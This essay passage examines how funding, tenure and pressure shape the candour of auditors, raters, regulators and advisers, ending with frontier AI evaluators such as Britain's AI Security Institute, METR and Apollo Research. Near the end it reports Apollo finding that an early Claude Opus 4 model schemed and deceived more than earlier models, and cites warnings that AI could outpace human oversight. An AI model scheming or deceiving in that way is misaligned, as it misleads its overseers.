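Suppose a plant's true particle reading is 200, the limit is 150 and the plant would like a report of 140. If the auditor's incentive to be accurate is c = 1 and its incentive to please the plant is m = 9, it reports 146, just inside the limit. If random assignment and central payment cut m to 1, the auditor reports 170. It also reports 170 if m stays at 9 but repeat checks and bonuses raise c to 9. Since either change could produce the same figure, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of independence.

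Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If the fund paid more but nobody checked the readings, auditors could pocket the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If the colleges checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old prices, they could not afford to take the measurements.

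There is some evidence on individual parts of the new system, though none of it comes from the lottery. Reported pollution under the new system fell through the first year, presumably because plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. There was no such jump under the old system. Auditors whose plants had recently received a surprise repeat check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, which suggests that fear of detection improved accuracy even when the plant was still paying the auditor.

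The audit reports were unusually bad before the trial. Regulators, auditors and plants had all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A less corrupt system would probably gain less. The trial also lasted only two years, and plants or auditors might in time have learned to bribe the people doing the repeat checks.

In 2015 the board made random assignment permanent, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the match. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, adds that plants now pay a fixed price for the audit. They still pay for their own assessment, but they cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the price. Drug companies' application fees are similar in that the regulator keeps them whatever it decides. Proposals to fund AI evaluators from a common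 pool would go further by removing the direct link between payer and assessor.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules. They require random assignment of auditors but leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still allows for audits assigned by a project's owner. If a government official's report contradicts the auditor's, the official's report prevails. The rules therefore protect auditors much better from the companies they audit than from the government.

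### When companies began paying for their own credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade, such as AA or BBB, for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on ratings when they buy bonds, and a better grade lets the bond's issuer borrow more cheaply. Investors used to pay the rating agencies, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

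For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while different people paid them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their grades for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P changed who paid it, its grades were lower than Moody's for the same bond. Afterwards, S&P's grades rose until the two no longer differed. A recovering economy should have lifted both agencies' grades, so it cannot explain why S&P caught up.

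Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The saving depends on investors not correcting for the change in who paid for the ratings.

The rise in S&P's grades was also limited to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, according to the journal version, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). S&P had the most to gain from generous grades on the first group, and issuers had the most to gain from them on the second.

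Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches and finds that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and predicted default earlier, relative to ratings that investors paid for. Where an issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company tended to be more profitable later. The proposed reason is that paying clients share private information with the agency.

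If this is right, payment affected both what S&P's analysts believed (t in the model) and how much they wanted to please (m). The uneven rise in grades doesn't settle which mattered more, because private information probably helps most with shaky companies, whose prospects are hardest to judge from outside, and their bonds were among those whose grades went up.

Later comparisons don't produce a simple rule about who should pay either. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors can also want inflated ratings. Some institutions have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond with a high interest rate gets a better grade than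 it deserves. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade these high-yielding bonds.

Closeness to the client may matter even when the source of the money is the same. Duflo and colleagues cite research on complex bundles of debt rated before the 2008 crisis, which found that, within one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

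### Marking your own project at the World Bank

The World Bank lends to governments for development projects. When a project ends, the bank team responsible writes a completion report and rates the results. The Independent Evaluation Group, which answers to the bank's board and not to its managers, then rates the project again using the same criteria. According to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025), the group does this for every completed project and reviewed 307 in the 2025 financial year.

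World Bank staff give higher ratings than the evaluators do. In 2008 the evaluators found significant differences between the two sets of ratings and warned the bank against over-optimism, according to *World Bank monitoring weak* (2008) by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the bank. The gap has lasted long enough that people inside the bank call it "the disconnect".

Even a small disconnect can matter, because the bank sets a target for the share of projects rated at least "moderately satisfactory". If the target is 80%, and staff give that rating or better to 84 projects out of 100 but the evaluators downgrade seven of them below it, the bank would meet its target on the staff's ratings but miss it on the evaluators', at 77%.

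Staff reasonably object that the evaluators know the project less well. A team may have worked on it for years, whereas the evaluator reads the team's report and interviews its last leader. If a project built rural clinics that are now full of patients, but nobody collected the attendance figures, the team knows that the project worked, but the evaluator can credit only what the report documents. Part of the gap would then reflect poor record-keeping rather than optimism. This is plausible, because in the blog post *Self-Evaluation and Learning* the evaluators judged only around 30% of the bank's monitoring and evaluation satisfactory.

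But relying on the report could also make evaluators too lenient. The team decides which evidence goes in, so an evaluator who never visits the clinics won't learn about closures the team leaves out. The European Commission's forecasters similarly picked up finance ministries' optimism along with their data. So the disconnect could exaggerate or understate how much staff overrate their own projects.

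Field studies could help to settle this. The evaluators also carry these out for about a fifth of the portfolio, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group* (2017). The objection would be right if the studies usually restored the staff's higher ratings, but if they lowered the evaluators' desk ratings, those ratings would have been too high.

The second rating has had a drawback. The evaluation group interviewed 110 managers and staff for a 2016 study of the bank's self-evaluation, summarised in *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*. It found that people paid too much attention to ratings and treated the reports as a matter of compliance, and that candour suffered. The group has since urged managers to worry less about the disconnect between the two ratings.

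Gujarat's auditors also wanted to match a second opinion, which made them more honest. The colleges providing that opinion took their own samples, so measuring was the only reliable way for an auditor to match them. A World Bank team can instead write a report that will satisfy the reviewer. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, the evaluators' average rating rose from 3.8 in 2013 to 4.3 in 2020, on a scale of one to six, before levelling off. Either better projects or better-written reports could explain the rise.

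### Why advisers are harder to check than auditors

The Gujarat reform depended on facts that someone else could measure within days. Advice often can't be checked this way. A growth forecast can't be compared with the outcome until a year or more later, and statisticians may then revise the outcome, as they did with British productivity. Nobody will ever observe how many people would have died in England under different Covid rules.

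Auditors also repeat the same task often, which makes bias easier to detect. If an assessor's random errors typically have size s and the bias has size b, it takes roughly (2s / b)² comparisons to distinguish the bias from chance. Auditors under Gujarat's old system understated pollution by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. If their random errors were about one standard deviation, about 44 comparisons would be enough. A team that visits 15 plants three times a year and measures seven pollutants each time takes 315 readings, so repeating a fifth of them gives 63 comparisons in a year. Readings from the same plant tend to be similar, so in practice it might take two years. If a fiscal watchdog overestimates growth by half a point, with random errors of 1.5 points, and publishes one year-ahead forecast each year, exposing the bias would take about 36 years.

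Random assignment requires several interchangeable assessors. The Gujarat trial had between 34 and 42 audit firms, all certified for the same work, and more volunteered than the researchers needed. But a country may have only a few people who can forecast its tax receipts or judge a new kind of vaccine, and some of them will already have worked for the party being assessed.

The arrangement also needs someone trustworthy to run it. Gujarat's board owned none of the plants and had no use for inaccurate readings. A government that wants its own budget assessed has no such neutral party, unless parliament takes the role. If the finance ministry ran the lottery and the fund, the government would still be choosing and paying its own examiners.

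## Why do formally independent bodies still hold back?

Few governments could assign their advisers by lottery, so most rely on legal protections such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal. These protections can fail because politicians find ways around them, or because experts keep quiet even when nobody has threatened them.

### How long regulators keep their jobs

Hanretty and Koop looked for signs of political interference in the careers of agency heads. They collected the dates in office of 321 heads of 87 regulators in 17 West European countries and calculated two measures for each agency. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a head serves. Vulnerability is the share of government changes that were followed by a new agency head within six months.

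Suppose an agency has had five heads in 20 years, and one of four changes of government brought a new head within six months. Its turnover is 0.25 heads a year and its vulnerability is 25%, compared with averages of 0.19 and 9% in Hanretty and Koop's study. They calculate how many standard deviations each figure is above the average (here 0.5 and 1.1) and subtract the mean of the two from 1. An average agency therefore scores 1, and this one scores about 0.2.

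Governments rarely dismissed the heads of these bodies, because most resigned first. More often, governments declined to reappoint a head whose term had ended. Portugal's competition chief lost the post this way after disputes with ministers over strict enforcement against former state-owned utilities. A ban on dismissal does not protect a regulator who needs the minister's approval for a second term.

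Formal independence was only modestly associated with actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection raised the score for actual independence by around 0.2, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, had more than twice the effect. Hanretty and Koop calculate that for Greece's financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to both become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator some of the strongest legal protection in the sample.

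Even the modest effect lost statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, and the link appeared only after they adjusted for the rule of law and the number of veto players. This implies that the strictest protections tend to be in countries where the law or the political system restrains politicians least, as Gilardi's theory of believable promises would predict.

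Some bodies are also freer in practice than on paper. Hanretty and Koop note that laws in Commonwealth countries often give ministers wide powers that nobody expects them to use routinely. Cartesi's *The political independence of regulatory agencies* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's argument that unwritten conventions can protect an agency when the law does not, because politicians think interference is wrong or fear a public backlash. This protection lasts only while politicians follow the convention.

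### Appointing a friend

A head who stays for many years may be independent, or may simply never annoy the government. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 people in their data who had served 12 years or more and found little sign of subservience. But their measure does not cover who gets appointed.

Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 appointments to senior posts at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. Appointees counted as partisan if, for example, they had belonged to a governing party, held office for it, stood as its candidate or worked for its politicians. The partisan share ranged from half in Austria to none in Denmark and Finland.

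Partisan appointments were more common at agencies with more legal independence. People affiliated with governing parties made up 14% of appointees in the least independent fifth of agencies, around 20% in the middle three fifths and 35% in the most independent fifth. After adjusting for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the rule of law and other factors, Ennser-Jedenastik estimated that the chance of a partisan appointment rose from 3% at an agency with no formal protection to between 26% and 28% at the most protected agency. The odds of a partisan appointment were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

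The proposed explanation starts from the familiar idea that politicians usually give more freedom to people who share their aims. By the same logic, a minister who has to give an agency its freedom will want it run by someone who shares the minister's aims and so doesn't need orders to pursue them.

The small model used earlier shows how this can defeat a reform. In its first example, true growth was 1%, the ministry wanted 2%, and better protection (k = 0.25 instead of 1) lowered the forecast from 1.5% to 1.2%. If the ministry responds by appointing an optimist who sincerely expects 1.6%, the forecast is (1.6 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 1.68%, which is less accurate than the 1.5% forecast before the reform, even though the forecaster is better protected.

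Ennser-Jedenastik cautions that patronage may come first, with countries that have a habit of it granting more legal independence because investors distrust them. The pattern also held within countries, which makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Party ties do not prove dishonesty, and the study did not test whether partisan appointees made different decisions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Strong legal protection makes the head of a body harder to remove, so a government has more reason to choose that person carefully. In earlier work, Ennser-Jedenastik found that strong protection also keeps heads with ties to the opposition in their posts. A watchdog run by a governing party's ally might therefore hold back criticism until the party loses an election and become outspoken afterwards, even though the watchdog's legal status hasn't changed.

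### Why the IMF did not warn

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews the economies of its member countries, usually every year. Its founding treaty says that its staff owe their duty entirely to the Fund and forbids governments to try to influence them. Yet in the years before the 2008 crisis, the IMF mainly expressed confidence in large banks and financial centres. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then its managing director, acknowledged that it had not warned "in a sufficiently early, pointed, and effective way", according to an IMF press release (2011).

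The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office works independently of the Fund's managers and at arm's length from its board. Its report *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined the years 2004–07 and put most of the blame on the staff's analysis. Staff were a close-knit group of macroeconomists who believed that crises were unlikely in rich countries with sophisticated markets. They ignored or misread data they already had, for example on credit growth.

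Fear also discouraged candour at the IMF. Several senior staff told its Independent Evaluation Office that expressing strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career". Nobody suffered for an assessment that agreed with the prevailing view and turned out to be wrong. This resembles the pull towards consensus in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory.

Staff also held back from criticising the governments with the most votes in the Fund. One said that you cannot speak truth to the authorities because "you're owned by these governments". Officials in some large rich countries openly pressed staff to tone down criticism, and governments sometimes asked the Fund to replace members of the team that assessed them. These requests for replacements were few, but staff across the organisation knew about them. Staff and managers reported no overt pressure over the United States, where the crisis began. The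 evaluators concluded that political constraints, except possibly self-censorship, were not a major cause of the failure.

Teams were more comfortable giving blunt assessments to smaller and poorer countries. Pressure is an obvious explanation, since these countries have less power over the organisation. But the evaluators also found that staff were in awe of the big central banks, which had more data and many highly qualified economists. Staff may have been gentler with Washington and London partly because they believed what officials there told them. In the model's terms, both the pressure (k) and the belief (t) differed between large and small countries.

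In their formal reply, IMF staff accepted the recommendations but disputed some of the diagnosis. They called "groupthink" as much a description as an explanation, and pointed out that the vast majority of financial experts elsewhere had also missed the crisis. They also warned that urging staff to stress risks more often could produce routine lists of dangers and more false alarms.

The evaluators' evidence on fear comes mostly from what people said after the crisis, when it may have been less embarrassing to admit to having been timid than to having been wrong. One department's survey of its own staff in October 2009 has the same weakness, but its answers are blunt. In the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff*, one respondent complained of having no incentive to be too critical of governments, "especially publicly". Another wrote that the department had "no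 courage to take on countries, especially G7". Just under half of the economists agreed that their ideas got a hearing.

### Interference that nobody reported

The US Government Accountability Office found a similar silence in American health agencies, which have much less formal independence than the IMF's staff because they are part of a government department. For *Scientific Integrity* (2022), its auditors asked four of these agencies, including the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for every internal complaint of political interference in scientific decisions between 2010 and 2021. The agencies could not identify any.

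The auditors then interviewed 16 employees at three of the agencies and opened a confidential hotline. Employees at all three described incidents they regarded as interference but had not reported. Some feared retaliation, some did not know how to report the problem, and others assumed their leaders already knew. A few at the CDC and the FDA believed that interference had led to findings being altered or suppressed, in some cases about Covid-19. The auditors did not check these accounts, and such a small group cannot show how common interference was.

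The agencies had taken the lack of complaints as a sign that there was no problem. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said they had no procedure for reporting political interference because they had not experienced any. FDA officials said they had not trained staff to make formal reports because there had been none.

An absence of complaints is weak evidence that there was no interference unless there are other reasons to think that staff would speak up. If 20 employees see interference and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If each had a 20% chance, the chance of no reports would be about 1%.

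The department and its agencies later defined political interference and wrote procedures for reporting it. In January 2025 the department added an optional training course. By March, according to GAO, 131 people at the CDC, 120 at the FDA and seven at the office for emergency preparedness had taken it. The emergency preparedness office had about 1,900 full-time employees in 2023. Even a good procedure would address only two of the three reasons employees stay silent, because those who fear retaliation have to believe that the protection will work.

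### Three punishments

Staff who fear punishment often have particular cases in mind. Three prominent ones involved different gaps in the law.

David Nutt, a psychiatrist, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which the government must by law consult before changing drug controls. In 2008 the council advised against tightening the law on cannabis, but ministers tightened it anyway. In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which Nutt criticised that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him the next day, saying that an adviser could not also campaign against government policy.

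The council's chair had no security of tenure. The law required ministers to consult the council but did not restrict their reasons for removing its chair. It was also unclear how far members could criticise policy in their own names. Five other members resigned within two weeks of the chair's removal. In 2010 the government published principles that promised advisers academic freedom but also asked both sides not to undermine mutual trust, which left room for another dispute.

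The council kept publishing after Nutt's dismissal. In March 2010 it recommended banning the stimulant mephedrone, as ministers wanted, and a member resigned, complaining of pressure from politicians and the press. But in January 2013 it advised against banning khat, a leaf chewed as a mild stimulant, and the government banned it anyway. Nutt set up an independent committee, and in November 2010 he and two colleagues published a ranking of 20 drugs in *The Lancet* that put alcohol first for overall harm. His dismissal had not silenced him or made the council always agree with ministers, although outsiders cannot know what its members chose to leave out.

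Hungary's Fiscal Council had much better protection against dismissal. Parliament created it in 2008 and elected its three members for nine-year terms. George Kopits, a former IMF economist, chaired it, and its own staff published forecasts and estimated the cost of new laws. In late 2010 the council criticised the budget of Viktor Orbán's new government. The governing party, which held two thirds of the seats in parliament, responded by cutting nearly all of the council's funding, and the council lost its staff.

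In this case the council had no secure budget, and nothing stood in the way of rewriting its law. Long terms are of little use to members with no office to lead. In 2011 a new council took over, consisting of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the country's president. The new constitution gave it the power to veto a budget, so it was formally stronger than the old one. But it had hardly any staff, and it mainly published short opinions on draft budgets instead of the detailed forecasts and costings the old council had produced. It never used the veto in its first decade.

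On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged, without producing evidence, that the figures had been rigged. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because some employers respond late.

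The commissioner has a four-year term, but the law lets the president end it early without giving a reason. For decades presidents had let commissioners serve out their terms, so the protection that failed was a convention in Vermeule's sense.

The bureau's next jobs report, in September 2025, also showed weak job growth. It put August's gain at 22,000 and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. A few days later the bureau estimated that employment in March 2025 had been 911,000 lower than it had reported. The estimate is weaker evidence of courage than the jobs report, because most of the period it covered fell under the previous president and the White House cited it as proof that the bureau needed new leadership.

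The bureau may have been harder to intimidate because career staff calculate its figures by published methods, finish them before the commissioner sees them, and release them on dates announced in advance. Sacking the commissioner therefore gave nobody an easy way to change the next number. Nutt's council relied on its members' judgement, so a dismissal could affect what the others felt able to recommend. In Hungary the government did the most lasting damage to published findings by removing the people who did the analysis, so it didn't need to frighten anybody.

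Three famous cases cannot show how often punishment silences advisers, since they are famous partly because the experts had already spoken. If a warning to one adviser keeps the rest quiet, there may be no case to study.

### Frank in private

Distance from government can also make experts less frank. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, an insider who shares a minister's aims can give more precise advice than an outsider whose motives the minister doubts. Officials may also tell a trusted insider things they would hide from a public critic. The IMF is a useful test because its economists advise governments confidentially and also write reports that the Fund usually publishes.

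Mannathoko's *Transparency Policy*, a background study for the IMF's evaluators, compiles a decade of surveys. In 2011, almost all mission chiefs, the economists who lead visits to member countries, said they were largely or completely candid in talks with governments, but many said they were less candid in their written reports to the IMF's board. Half felt that the expectation of publication constrained what they wrote, up from 40% in 2008. In a 2005 survey, more than a quarter admitted to withholding information or significantly diluting a message on an important issue.

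Governments described the same pattern. In 2008 about 92% of the officials who responded thought the reports were candid enough, but 44% said they got franker messages separately. In a 2007 evaluation, some officials admitted withholding data from the Fund or avoiding certain subjects because they feared the information would reach the board or the public. Publication could therefore reduce what the economists learn as well as what they write.

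Governments could also ask for changes to a report before publication. Between 2006 and mid-2009, 93% of published reports on rich countries contained corrections, compared with 44% of those on low-income countries. The rules allowed governments to correct facts, but about a quarter of changes went further and toned down the message. Mannathoko cites a sample of 30 heavily corrected reports in which countries influential enough to have their own seat on the board obtained an average of seven corrections outside the rules, while other countries obtained one. A mission chief who expects weeks of argument over a paragraph has good reason to leave it out.

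In surveys for the IMF's *Transparency Policy Review* (2013), the main concern of board members and officials was still that the Fund applied its rules on changing reports unevenly, and some objected to the high rate of changes to reports on rich countries. Under guidance the IMF issued in 2026, governments cannot have a passage deleted merely because it is politically sensitive. These rules protect what staff have already written, but they do not stop staff from leaving something out of the draft.

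Outsiders can do little to check how frank the private advice is. The surveys rely on mission chiefs and officials, who have reasons to describe their conversations as honest, and many did not reply. In 2002 IMF staff tested this more directly by comparing 117 published reports with 97 unpublished ones, and found little difference in whether they covered sensitive subjects. But the staff did not check how bluntly the reports discussed those subjects, and a comparison of written reports could not include what economists said in meetings.

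Frank private advice is hardest to detect when it works. If an adviser talks a finance minister out of a reckless tax cut, the public sees a sensible budget and a mild report. The public would see the same thing if the adviser had said nothing and the minister had dropped the idea for other reasons.

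## How independent are the bodies that test frontier AI, and how frank have they been?

Governments sometimes hid data from the IMF's economists but rarely refused them access. AI companies can refuse evaluators access because their models and development records are private property, and in most countries no law gives outsiders a right to examine them. Many bodies that test frontier AI therefore rely on the companies they assess to provide evidence.

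Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), are government teams. METR is an American non-profit that tests models and reviews their developers' safety claims. Apollo Research is a British company best known for testing whether models deceive people. The EU's scientific panel consists of outside experts who advise the officials enforcing the EU's AI law. The International AI Safety Report surveys published research and involves no testing. It is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by about 30 governments.

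### Formal independence in December 2026

| Body | Appointment | Tenure and removal | Budget | Agenda | Access to information | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Its ministry appoints the directors | No term fixed in law | Ministry money, roughly $80 million a year | Ministers can set it | Voluntary; it cannot compel a company | Publishes often, but has no legal right to |
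| CAISSI (US) | The government appoints the director | No fixed term; one director lasted days | $10 million a year of federal money | Its department, and informally the White House | Voluntary | Halted since June 2026 |
| METR | Chooses its own staff | No government or company can remove them | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | Its own, within what companies agree to | By agreement with each company | Negotiated; companies can redact |
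| Apollo Research | Chooses its own staff | No government or company can remove them | Sells its services, including to developers | Largely what customers want tested | By agreement with each company | Negotiated; some findings appear in developers' own documents |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission chooses members, who must be independent of AI developers | Two years, renewable | The Commission supports it | Answers requests and can raise alerts itself | Can ask the Commission to demand information from developers | Alerts go to the Commission |
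| International AI Safety Report | The British government chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Edition by edition | The British government pays for the secretariat | Governments set the scope and the writers decide the content | Published research | Governments do not approve the text |

The two government teams have almost the same, very low level of formal independence. The British one describes itself as a research organisation within its ministry, and in 2025 a minister changed its name and remit without needing a new law. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a committee of MPs that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had also "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed.

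METR and Apollo are independent of ministers but need the companies' cooperation. The EU panel is the only one of the six backed by legal powers of compulsion, although the Commission decides whether to use them. The panel is new and its alerts go to officials first, so outsiders have little evidence to judge its candour.

The International AI Safety Report has the strongest protection for its text. Its writers have the final word, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line. Kyle's letter cited the 2025 edition's warning that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. But the report surveys published research, so it cannot use evidence that companies keep private, which in 2026 included some of the most important evidence.

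### The letter to the British prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the British institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister that current safety techniques had significant limitations (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They saw "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

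This is a plain statement from a body with no legal protection. Based on its formal independence alone, we would have expected a milder one.

The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027.

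The warning that nobody knows how to control AI may have been unwelcome at first. Just before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. Any prime minister might also prefer not to hear this about a technology the government is relying on for growth.

But by the time the letter arrived, Burnham had good reasons to want it, because it gave scientific backing to an announcement he already meant to make. He told the committee that he had said in September that AI would be at the very top of Britain's G20 agenda. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne posted (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he says that the letter "came in yesterday" but that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. A government does not usually prepare four principles and a new Cabinet committee overnight, so he probably knew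 its substance beforehand.

In the earlier model, pressure from the sponsor distorts a published finding only if the sponsor wants something other than the truth. Suppose the directors privately rate the danger at 7 out of 10, and the prime minister would be content to hear 7. They report 7 whether the pressure on them (k) is zero or enormous. The letter therefore shows that the institute can be blunt when that suits its sponsor, but it is almost no evidence of how large k is.

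The institute also stands to gain from alarming findings. The latest Budget included an extra £500 million for a package covering model testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. The government has not tied that money to the letter, which came afterwards, but testing bodies generally do better when ministers think there is a lot to test. The directors' repeated statements of uncertainty weakened the case for more money, which counts in the directors' favour.

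The letter was handled better than the scientists' advice in the BSE affair, when ministers repeated the reassuring half of the conclusion and dropped the warning. Burnham read out the letter's hedges along with its warning, and anyone could check his quotations against the full text the same day. Still, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, attributed to the letter the remark that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment on the letter, and the passage he had just read out calls the matter highly uncertain.

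A harder test of the institute's candour would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as evidence that a model it had bought for the civil service was unsafe. The institute has also been slow to answer to parliament. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week. The delay could equally be due to workload or caution.

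### Pressure from companies

The institute might also hold back criticism to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it cannot require them to give it access to their models.

So far the institute's access has often been good. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister described it as one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. Both are among the most capable models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. In April the institute had published an evaluation showing that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Other governments took an interest in this work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But Anthropic was already restricting the model because of its hacking ability, so the institute was confirming something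 the developer had announced.

Later in the year, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. An opposition leader raised the report in parliament. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was punishing the institute, and a company may have legal or security reasons for holding a model back. Governments can also block access. Manthorpe wrote that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable had alarmed AI thinkers outside the United States. The institute's staff know that a company could withdraw access after a harsh finding, and this matters for their candour.

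The November letter was fairly safe for the institute in this respect. The passages that Burnham read out named no company, and he told MPs that some in the AI laboratories were also worried and wanted governments to intervene. The institute was therefore criticising the state of the science when parts of the industry were doing the same. Saying that a named model should not be released would be riskier for it.

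In 2025 Apollo, which sells its services, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived more than earlier models, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. It is encouraging that the company being assessed published the criticism. But Anthropic released the card together with a later version of the model, which it said had largely fixed the problem. The criticism was out of date by the time anybody read it, and so was easier to publish. We do not know what would have happened if Apollo had objected to the final version a week before launch.

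### The American centre stops publishing

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, moving the emphasis away from safety, and has since renamed it again. Developers give it models voluntarily.

The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre has had no permanent leader since, and the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is its acting director.

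In June, between the two departures, an order barred the centre from publishing its evaluations of AI models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity, to protect colleagues who still worked there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead mentioned the president's new task force on "super intelligence", the term he prefers to AI, and a report on risks he had requested from his science advisers.

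Critics quoted in the same story worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and a poor, leaderless office inside a standards agency may be ignored however independent it is. Crawford and Sobel's theory and the IMF economists' franker private advice also lend some support to this second view.

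As with the IMF, though, outsiders cannot tell whether a body is being frank in private or saying nothing. A body can also be close to its government and still publish, as Britain's institute does even though it is as close to its government as a body can be. So the hope of more prominence might justify the informal reporting, but not the public silence.

Before the order, the centre's public record was a weak test of its candour. Its best-known evaluation, from September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well have been accurate, but an administration competing with China would have welcomed the finding.

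The two government teams are evidence against the idea that legal status explains candour. Their formal status is nearly identical, but in the same half-year one issued its starkest warning yet and the other stopped publishing. The most obvious difference is what their governments wanted, which can change with an election or a new minister. Burnham's successor could stop the institute from publishing without passing a law.

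### What METR has been free to publish

METR does not answer to any government. It relies on donations, and says on its website that avoiding or disclosing conflicts of interest is a priority. Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations, and that it has to compete with them for staff.

Companies do give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell AI use. The tokens have some value, but information matters more to METR, which would have nothing to report if no company gave it access. METR's staff could also earn more by moving to the companies they assess, and Gilardi and Maggetti use such moves as one measure of how close a regulator is to its industry. Donors may influence METR in the opposite direction, since people who fund an AI safety group presumably already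 worry about AI.

METR's right to publish has grown over time, along with its access.

| Work | What METR saw | What the company could remove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | Everything, under non-disclosure agreements | METR had no right to tell outsiders its findings |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about misaligned AI, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing removed |
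| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Conclusions published; most of the best evidence removed |

The description of the early tests comes from *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which asks readers not to regard METR as having "audited" either model.

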